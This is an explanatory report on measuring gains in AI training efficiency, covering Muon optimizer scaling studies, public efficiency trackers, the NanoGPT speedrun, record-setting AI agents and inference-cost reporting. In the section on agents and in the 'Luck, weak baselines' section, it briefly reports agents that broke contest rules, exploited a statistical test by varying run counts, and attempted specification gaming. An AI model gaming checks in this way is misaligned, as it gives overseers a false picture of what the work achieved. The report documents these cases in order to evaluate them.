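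In the speedrun, weight decay in its usual form had done more harm than good. Without it, Muon learned faster at first, but in longer runs some parameters grew too large. The version best suited to the speedrun therefore lacked the weight decay that the larger model needed. In independent tests, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also found, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, that the original Muon got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew from 124 million to 720 million parameters, while the version with weight decay did well at every size.

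Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers, and found that some lost their advantage in larger models or longer runs. Lion and Signum use only the sign of an averaged gradient, so they move every parameter by the same amount. With reasonably large batches (the amount of text processed between updates), both beat AdamW in short runs at 124 million parameters. At 720 million, they fell behind it even with large batches. Sophia beat AdamW in the shortest runs at 720 million parameters but fell well behind in longer ones. The researchers warn that methods which do well in short speedruns may not be the best for realistic training lengths.

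### A gain that shrank, and a reply

The most discouraging evidence about Muon came from a Stanford study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. On the smaller models, the researchers tuned every optimizer one setting at a time, repeating the process until no single change helped.

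To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results at each model size:

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

L is the final loss and D is the number of training tokens. They used this curve to calculate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match the other optimizer's loss, then divided that by the number of tokens the other optimizer used. Since both runs train the same network, the ratio is also a compute-equivalent gain, apart from the small amount of compute used by the optimizer itself.

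Developers had claimed twofold speedups for many of these optimizers, but none exceeded 1.4-fold. Poor tuning of AdamW explains a good part of the difference. Several earlier studies had used the learning rate from GPT-3's recipe, and adjusting that one setting made AdamW nearly twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

The gains also shrank as models grew. Muon and SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer had an advantage on benchmarks. Models trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. If the decline continued as a straight line on logarithmic axes, the efficiency gain would vanish at around three billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon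 would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion.

Wen and colleagues' results raise a problem for reading efficiency from learning curves. Researchers normally lower the learning rate gradually at the end of training, and the curves of two optimizers can cross during this stage, sometimes more than once. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs. Hernandez and Brown, who read most of their figures from the middle of a run, suggested that tuning for the final score and tuning for an early target might be fairly compatible. That may be true of their image classifiers, but it doesn't hold for these optimizers. A record meant to guide scaling would need separate finished runs at several budgets, which take more compute than reading a curve from a run already done.

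The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best at up to four times the usual ratio of text to model size, but SOAP was better at eight times. This matters because companies often train far beyond the usual ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking gain came from badly chosen settings for the larger models. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and apply a rule to get settings for the large one. Small errors in the rule matter a great deal because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

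They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. As the network got wider, they scaled the learning rate by a formula derived for each optimizer and reduced weight decay in proportion to the width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the small model's settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon by a rule that suits AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size, about what Wen and colleagues had found.

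Weight decay is a likely cause. In common software, each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the weight-decay setting times the learning rate. AdamW needs a lower learning rate in a wider network, so the shrinking weakens automatically. Muon's best learning rate hardly changes with width in most of the network, so the shrinking becomes too strong unless someone lowers the weight-decay setting. Wen and colleagues adjusted weight decay with scale for AdamW, but for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate, because a fixed weight decay had worked well enough on the smaller models. They report checking their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

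Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the settings of all four optimizers on larger models and found nothing better. That makes their steady 1.4-fold gain somewhat more credible than the decline, at least at the usual ratio of text to parameters. They didn't test the much longer runs that Wen and colleagues included.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original Stanford study, then came to a similar diagnosis. It linked the shrinking gain to constant weight decay and replaced that with a method called Hyperball. Hyperball rescales each weight matrix to its original overall size after every step and makes each update a fixed fraction of that size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% more efficient than AdamW. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% more efficient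 than AdamW, and its advantage grew with longer training.

Hyperball typically started slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtook it only as the learning rate fell, so anyone comparing them partway through would have picked the wrong method. Wen, Dang and colleagues also report a test on a model with eight billion parameters, where Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Both runs used settings chosen by hand, so some of the difference could come from tuning.

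### Muon in large models

Meanwhile, companies were already using Muon to train large models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a variant called MuonClip, which limits some of the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. The developers of GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, also used Muon. The settings collected in *MeqMuon* (2026) show that the method carried over with little change. The typical size of Muon's updates was 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

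A company's choice of Muon shows that its engineers expected a benefit, but measuring any benefit would require training the same large model again with AdamW. The measured gains all come from smaller models, and they are inconsistent. The result closest to Moonshot's is in *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025), where Muon needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute and the gain increased slightly with model size.

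| Study | Parameters | Muon's compute-equivalent gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | About 2-fold throughout |
| *Muon: Training and Trade-offs* | Several sizes | 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold, rising slightly with size |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | Up to 1.4-fold, falling to 1.1-fold |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | About 1.4-fold throughout |
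| Wen, Dang and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1-fold, or 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold with Hyperball |

The twofold figures are probably too high. Wen, Hall and colleagues criticise Moonshot's comparison for using the same settings for both optimizers and for relying on unfinished runs. A 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain over a well-tuned AdamW is easier to defend and is close to what Jordan and colleagues had found in the speedrun.

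The best public comparison at larger scale comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models with each optimizer. One had 30 billion parameters, used three billion of them per token, and was trained on three trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, used eight billion per token, and was trained on one trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 35 times the compute of the largest run by Wen, Hall and colleagues.

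Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models, but its advantage on benchmarks was uneven. On the smaller model, with the same batch size, Muon scored 2.9 points higher on mathematics and tied on coding. On the larger model, it scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. This second comparison is less controlled, because the Muon run used batches twice as big and built up to them gradually. Khona and colleagues don't convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain, so their work supports the claim that Muon keeps its lead but doesn't show how big that lead is in compute.

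These runs make the predicted reversal at seven billion parameters look unlikely, though they don't test it directly. Wen, Hall and colleagues made the prediction for ordinary dense Transformers trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas NVIDIA's models had a different design and were trained on far more text.

SOAP had more trouble. To save time, the public version updated part of its calculation only about once every ten steps, and those updates left out the newest gradient. On a 621-million-parameter model trained with very large batches, this made the loss jump up and down early on, but the model recovered. On an eight-billion-parameter model, training broke down and ended far worse than with AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed the fault by updating at every step and including the current gradient. The repaired SOAP did about as well as Muon, and a further refinement put it slightly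 ahead on a 30-billion-parameter model. Anyone who had tried only the public version at eight billion parameters would have concluded that SOAP doesn't scale.

### What would test a new method

Muon followed the path that Hernandez and Brown described, from a record set with little compute to use in some of the largest models, but it is a single example, chosen because it succeeded. Wen, Hall and colleagues list nine other optimizers or optimizer variants with published speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times. They tested some of these and measured much smaller speed-ups, and for Sophia they found no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters. Nobody has counted how often efficiency records lead to better large models.

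The most efficient method is most likely to be the best one to scale up if it leads at several model sizes by a margin that isn't shrinking. A method whose lead is shrinking can still be worth using, because a 1.1-fold saving on a very large run is a lot of compute, but other methods may overtake it at larger sizes. A single efficiency record at an easy target is the weakest evidence, because small networks have a built-in advantage there.

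In a proper test, researchers would tune both the new method and the baseline at three or four model sizes and derive a rule for how each method's settings should change with size. They would then write down a prediction for a model several times larger than any they had tuned, train it with both methods to the end of the schedule, and publish the result whichever way it came out. Doubling and halving the main settings at the largest size would show whether a disappointing result came from the method or the rule. At least one comparison should use far more text than usual, since that changed the ranking of Muon and SOAP.

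The obvious missing experiment for Muon is to train a dense model with seven billion parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the result but didn't run the experiment. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the model on 140 billion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Each run would take roughly 4,000 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its top speed, or under three days on 64 of them. A 130-million-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters takes about an hour and a half on a single chip. Many university groups could set a record with the small model, but far fewer could pay for several of the larger runs.

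## What happened when efficiency records were tracked in public?

OpenAI opened its tracker in May 2020 as a GitHub repository with four targets. Two were the accuracies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The other two were the scores of two older systems, Seq2Seq and GNMT, on English-to-French translation. To enter a record, people had to file a pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files) with updated tables and the calculation behind the new figure. OpenAI allowed image classifiers to train only on ImageNet's pictures but put no limits on the training data for translation.

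A copy of the repository from June 2025 lists the same twelve entries that OpenAI started with five years earlier. The newest is EfficientNet, from May 2019. The folder for entrants' calculations contains only a placeholder file named "analysis_goes_here".

This is probably largely because entering took a fair amount of work for little reward. An entrant had to calculate the compute used by a finished training run, often for a target that the best models had passed years earlier. Entrants had no shared code to start from, and their only reward was a listing in a table.

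### Contests scored in time and money

DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers started in 2017, attracted many entries. It set tasks and target scores, such as 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and measured the time and cloud-computing cost needed to reach them. Entrants chose their own networks and machines. In 2018 fast.ai, a small teaching and research group, trained an ImageNet classifier in 18 minutes for about $40 of rented computing, which showed that people without a big laboratory could compete. The results are weak evidence about algorithms alone, because only a factor of about ten in the 184-fold fall in training cost came from doing less arithmetic.

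The Stanford team stopped taking new entries in March 2020, two months before OpenAI launched its tracker, and directed people to MLPerf. A group of companies and universities had started MLPerf in 2018, and the non-profit MLCommons now runs it. MLPerf measures the minutes needed to reach a fixed score on each of several tasks. Entrants review one another's submissions before publication.

In MLPerf's main division, everyone trains the same model in essentially the same way so that buyers can compare machines. Entrants can mainly improve the chips, the software that drives them and the number of chips. Hardware makers have the most to gain from a good result and can assemble the biggest machines, so they and the cloud companies came to dominate the results. Someone who finds a network that needs half the compute can't enter it in the main division. A separate division allows new methods but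 gets far fewer entries. MLPerf has lasted, but mainly as a record of hardware progress.

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons contest, instead fixed the models and the hardware (eight NVIDIA V100 chips) and let entrants change only the training algorithm. Each algorithm had to work on eight tasks, from image classification to speech recognition, and on variants that the organisers chose after the deadline. In the main track, every entry got the same number of tuning trials, which made the amount of tuning explicit, much as Dodge and colleagues had wanted.

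In the 2024 results, a version of Shampoo won the main track by training about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard optimizer. That speedup is within the range that careful studies of optimizers later found, and far below the twofold gains some developers had claimed. The drawback is that scoring one entry takes many full training runs on every task, so nobody can go from an idea to a record within a day.

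### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) takes this target from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes.

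Contestants can change the network, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but they must use the same stream of training text. Nearly every record comes with a public log and the full code, and the next contestant starts from that code.

| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions |
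| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | More modern network design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | New attention software and a much longer context |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes |
| Late 2025 | About 2.2 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes found by an AI system |

Jordan's log gives the times up to January 2025. The later times come from Srivastava's *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (2025), the evaluation group METR (2026), and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Recursive, an AI company, reports that its system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. A post by Wang (2026) gives the new record as 77.34 seconds.

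Two runs of the same code end with slightly different losses, so a lucky run can look like a record. In November 2024, BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* copied rules that only suggested aiming for a loss of 3.278 to stay safely under the 3.28 target. By February 2025, contestants had to supply enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss was no higher than 3.28. If the true average were above the target, results that good would turn up less than 1% of the time.

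Jordan also had to tighten the timing rules. One software setting saved about three seconds per run but needed about 25 minutes of preparation that didn't count towards the time. After the 21st record, Jordan banned the setting and began timing the first ten training steps, which had previously been left out. Under the new rules, that record's time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

Because the contest measures training time, some records don't reflect any improvement in learning. The seventh came from upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. But such gains can't account for most of the progress. By early 2025, the time had fallen 15-fold, and the amount of text needed to reach the same loss had fallen about 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion.

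The speedrun record improved much faster than people invent better algorithms. Its 31-fold gain in the 22 months to March 2026 is about 6.5-fold a year. METR cites two analyses, by Whitfill and by Gundlach, that start instead from the original GPT-2 in 2019, and both find that FLOP efficiency improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

The difference comes mostly from catching up with published research. With help from Anthropic's Claude, METR sorted all 77 records by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. The early contestants were adding several years of published research to a deliberately old-fashioned model, much as the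 CPLEX developers added thirty years of theory to their software in 1998.

METR sorted the records by how hard each idea was to find, and attributes about 21 of the 31-fold gain to shallow or moderate ideas, such as switching to a new library or adjusting a setting. These judgements are subjective, and the records include only ideas that worked.

### Who got the credit

The speedrun is the best evidence so far for Hernandez and Brown's claim that tracking efficiency would give credit to people with little compute. By March 2026 it had 36 contributors. Jordan offers publicity as the prize, inviting record holders to post their results and "vacuum up all the clout". Jordan never wrote a formal paper on Muon, doubting that good-looking results in papers show whether an optimizer works. Srivastava quotes Jordan as saying, "I only trust speedruns." Companies have since used Muon to train some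 of the largest open models.

In 2025, Larry Dial contributed most of the changes that cut the record from three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Dial describes having no job in AI, no colleagues in the field and only six months of spare-time experience with language models. The speedrun provided feedback that would otherwise have been hard to get. A run of that length costs roughly a dollar, at about $24 an hour for eight H100s, but finding an improvement takes many runs, and Dial reports having a smaller bank balance as a result.

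Labour is the bigger expense. In a second analysis, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. At that rate, cutting the record from three minutes to 1.43 minutes took roughly 1,200 hours of mostly unpaid work, worth about $185,000. METR calls its estimate highly uncertain.

The arrangement also depends on an active maintainer. When Dial's post came out, the repository's owner was inactive, so readers had to look for the newest records among the unprocessed pull requests.

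### Counting steps, dollars or FLOP

Jordan later added an optimizer track that counts training steps instead of time. The network and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer, its settings and the starting values of the parameters. This makes it easier to see what an optimizer contributes. But an optimizer that does much more computation per step can win without making training cheaper.

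Karpathy's nanochat tracks the time needed to match the full-size GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), a nanochat run did this in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for $73, whereas the original GPT-2 took 168 hours to train on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, including savings from cheaper hardware. Many of the latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, which suggests that at least some of its tricks also work on a larger model.

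The speedrun from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is closest to what Hernandez and Brown had asked for. Contestants choose their own compute budget and report total FLOP and the loss. The leaderboard can then show the best result at each compute level, so a method that is good only at small scale doesn't automatically look like the overall winner.

### Records set by AI agents

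Since late 2025, some of the record holders have been AI agents, language models that write code and run experiments on their own. METR counts four such records by March 2026, each with a human co-contributor. The agents' ideas were shallow to moderate in depth, as were most recent human ideas. One agent, Station, found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, which people had missed for months. Nobody has published how much compute these agents used, how often they failed or how closely people guided them.

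*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had set a much easier test. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent has to reproduce a known record, starting from the previous record's code and, in some versions, with hints about the change. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

A year later, AI agents were setting new records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company ran two agents on the optimizer track, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In about 10,000 runs, the Claude agent cut the number of steps needed to reach the target to 2,930, and the GPT-5.5 agent cut it to 2,950. The best human result was 2,990.

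The Claude agent's 2% lead took a lot of compute. The two agents used about 14,000 hours of H200 time, which would cost around $42,000 even at the H100 price in Karpathy's figures. Prime Intellect, however, used chips that would otherwise have been idle. The company's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or needed a restart. The Claude agent lost about 22 hours in the first session because it repeatedly declared itself finished and waited for instructions.

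Both agents depended heavily on other people's work. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, and part of the winning recipe came from Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human contributor had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

In August the company repeated the test on a larger scale and without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726. By then the latest entry on the public track had a claimed result of 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap without seeing any of the recent entries. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The better models found much the same ideas as the others but tested them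 more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and removing parts that had stopped helping.

On the main speedrun, METR compared agents with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR gave six agents the record code from March 2026 and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. At a human cost of $2,500 per 1% improvement, even the best agent was better value only for improvements of up to about 1.2%. Most of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks a better setup would have cost less without changing the result much.

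In another test, the company Intology gave agents 2.7 days on eight H100s. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

These contests suit agents unusually well because the goal is a single number, an experiment takes minutes, and there are many published ideas to combine. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI that lacks most of these advantages. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt by a recent model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

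Agents can already do much of the work of lowering an efficiency record, but the records are a poor guide to whether agents can invent an optimizer as significant as Muon. Trackers will therefore receive improvements faster, and checking them will matter more.

### Luck, weak baselines and a single scale

A p < 0.01 test makes a lucky pass unlikely for one entry, but not over thousands of attempts. If 100 useless changes each have a 1% chance of passing, one will pass on average. In METR's test, the agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but the gain disappeared when METR reran their final code. Prime Intellect found that earlier agents exploited the statistical test by varying the number of runs. It therefore required exactly eight runs on fixed random seeds, with an average loss below 3.27859, a threshold a recipe would pass by luck about once in a thousand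 tries.

The choice of test noticeably affects the step count. The public optimizer track accepted one entry at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter test. That 40-step difference is two-thirds of the Claude agent's lead over the human record in May. Agents may also cheat. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on a similar image classification contest and found both a record and attempts to satisfy the rules without doing the intended task. Public code makes such tricks easier to catch, provided someone reads it.

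Weak baselines are another problem. The 3,250-step entry was a tuned version of the optimizer track's baseline, but Prime Intellect's agents had initially tried to beat 3,500 steps. Measured from 3,500, tuning alone saves 7% of the steps, more than three times the Claude agent's lead in May, so a new optimizer that beats only the untuned baseline may add nothing beyond what tuning achieves.

The order of the records creates a similar difficulty in the main speedrun. Each new idea gets credit for the time it saves beyond everything before it, so the same idea might have saved more or less if someone had added it earlier. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* rearranges the speedrun's changes to build stronger plain models for comparison. Contestants could also check whether older components still help by removing each in turn, as Prime Intellect's agents did. One thorough round of this,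 with some retuning, cut about 20 steps from the Claude agent's record because some components were making results worse.

The most common complaint is that the tricks won't work on larger models. Jordan accepts this for some of them, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, but points to a test with 1.5 billion parameters. In October 2024, a scaled-up version of the speedrun code matched GPT-2's performance on a common-sense benchmark for $233. Karpathy's reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the same code was about 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's, so most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Nobody has published a similar test of the much more specialised code from 2026.

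There is also a medium track, which started from a model with 350 million parameters. Having two sizes makes it easier to spot tricks that work at only one, but both are tiny by current standards. Marin's approach of accepting any budget works better, provided that people submit the same method at several budgets.

Finally, the NanoGPT speedrun doesn't limit how much text a model can train on, so an entry can use more text as long as it finishes sooner. This matters if companies start to run out of good data. Entrants also get no credit for choosing better text, even though that may be the main source of recent progress in small models.

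The Slowrun, a contest by Q Labs, addresses the shortage of training data by fixing the training set at 100 million tokens and awarding the record to the lowest loss. It has separate tracks for different amounts of compute, including one with almost no limit. Contestants use very different approaches in each track, so a single leaderboard would have hidden methods that are best at only one compute budget. In Nanochat, the target is a score on a set of tests, and contestants can choose whatever training text gets them there soonest.

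## Should the cost of answering be reported too?

The clock in the NanoGPT speedrun stops when training ends, and Hernandez and Brown also counted only training compute. Neither measure includes inference cost, the compute or money spent when a trained model answers. Leaving it out mattered little for image classifiers, because a classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture and can't improve its answer by working longer. But reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents may call a model hundreds of times during one task. Either can score higher without further training by using more computation per question.

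OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, showed this in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 75.7% within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the errors. A list of top scores would include only the 87.5%, which combines the effects of method and spending. Hernandez and Brown had made the same complaint about training.

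More training can also halve the errors. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate from an idealised model that this takes about 90 times as much training compute. That multiple is similar to the one for answering, but it applies to a very different total. Training happens only once, while answering uses compute for every question.

ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons, and a harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

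| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

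One trained model scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. More effort mostly lowered the total cost, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner makes fewer moves. The harness mattered more than the effort. At high effort, switching to the provider's harness nearly doubled the score and more than halved the cost.

Companies would like to choose the harness themselves. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using two settings of its own, ahead of the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts such differences "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

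### Cost beside the score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different effort levels. The plots highlight cheap systems that would be easy to miss in a ranking by score. In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, the winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

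Cost can also distinguish systems with the same score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models from 2026 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The table has no cost column, so readers can't tell from it which model is cheapest.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, added cost per task to its Intelligence Index in June 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the total cost of running a model on all the tests in the index by the number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. The company also publishes time per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes, about twice as long as Opus 4.8, because it wrote more tokens.

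These figures are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 per task in July and, after changes to the tests, at $1.99 by late September. Scores also change between versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October.

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that agent evaluations should report cost. An agent can become more accurate just by calling the model again, and they found that some elaborate coding agents did no better than much cheaper strategies such as retrying. Artificial Analysis now reports cost per task for coding agents. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the company's Coding Agent Index at about 60% of the cost. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial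 Analysis, 2026) attributes the lower cost to Astra using the fewest tokens of any agent in the index.

### The Pareto frontier

With two numbers for each system, there is usually no single winner. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. If two systems tie on one measure, the one that is worse on the other drops out. These four systems are from version 4.3 of the index, as reported by Artificial Analysis:

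| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | Yes |

Terra drops off the frontier because GLM-5.3-Flash gets the same score for 18% of the cost. Luna has the lowest score but stays on the frontier because it is the cheapest in the table. Moving from Luna to GLM-5.3-Flash adds four points for seven cents more per task, while the next eleven points cost another $3.01. Buyers have to decide how much a better answer is worth to them.

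A model's place on the frontier can depend on a very small difference in score. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53 and cost $7.63. Artificial Analysis still places it on the full frontier with GPT-6 Astra, presumably because its unrounded score is slightly higher. The test may not be precise enough to justify paying more than twice as much for that difference.

Cost per task includes the tasks that a system fails. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per solved task, which in the ARC-AGI-2 example is $0.83 for the contest winner and $5.85 for Opus 4.5. This comparison still favours the contest winner, but it is misleading for someone who needs to solve puzzles that only Opus 4.5 can solve.

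### The falling price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the frontier moves. They collected the lowest available token prices for each model from archived Artificial Analysis pages covering April 2024 to October 2025. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark gave the price of running it. They then fitted a regression much like the ones used for training compute:

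log(price) = a + b · logit(score) + c · year

The logit is the log-odds of the score, and c is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. If c is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of 5.3 (e^1.67) each year. The main version includes only models on the frontier, so it excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

This price can fall because of better methods, cheaper chips or companies accepting lower profits. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The team then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, since they estimated that the cost of a given hardware performance falls 30% a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, this adjustment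 reduces the yearly factor by which the price fell from 4.6 to 3.2 (4.6 × 0.7). The table gives these yearly factors.

| Benchmark | All frontier models | Open frontier models | Open frontier models, hardware removed | All open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | | | |

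The headline estimate that algorithmic progress makes answers about three times cheaper each year comes from the third column. The hardware adjustment is a small source of error. If 30% is instead the yearly gain in performance per dollar, the correct divisor is 1.3, which gives about 3.5.

Which models are included matters far more. Among all open models, the GPQA-Diamond estimate is 0.85, meaning that the price rose slightly after the hardware adjustment, though the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers build many models for other goals, such as speed. But a frontier also includes only the extremes, as do lines drawn through training-efficiency records, so the threefold figure describes the best available offer better than the typical model.

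Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a separate study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that period is two years, the gain is only about 1.8-fold a year.

Prices also fell faster for higher scores, by 31-fold a year for models in the top GPQA-Diamond group and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Even so, the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are often bigger and reason for longer.

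Distillation may explain much of the fall in price, because it lets a small model reach a score that previously required a much bigger one, which makes each answer cheaper. Even if small models improve no faster than large ones once every company uses distillation, the price of any fixed score keeps falling, because a small model of the same size can learn more from a better large model. Users do save money, but the lower price is weaker evidence of better algorithms, because we can't tell from the price of running a small model how much compute went into the large model it learned from.

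### Reasoning shifts the cost from training to answering

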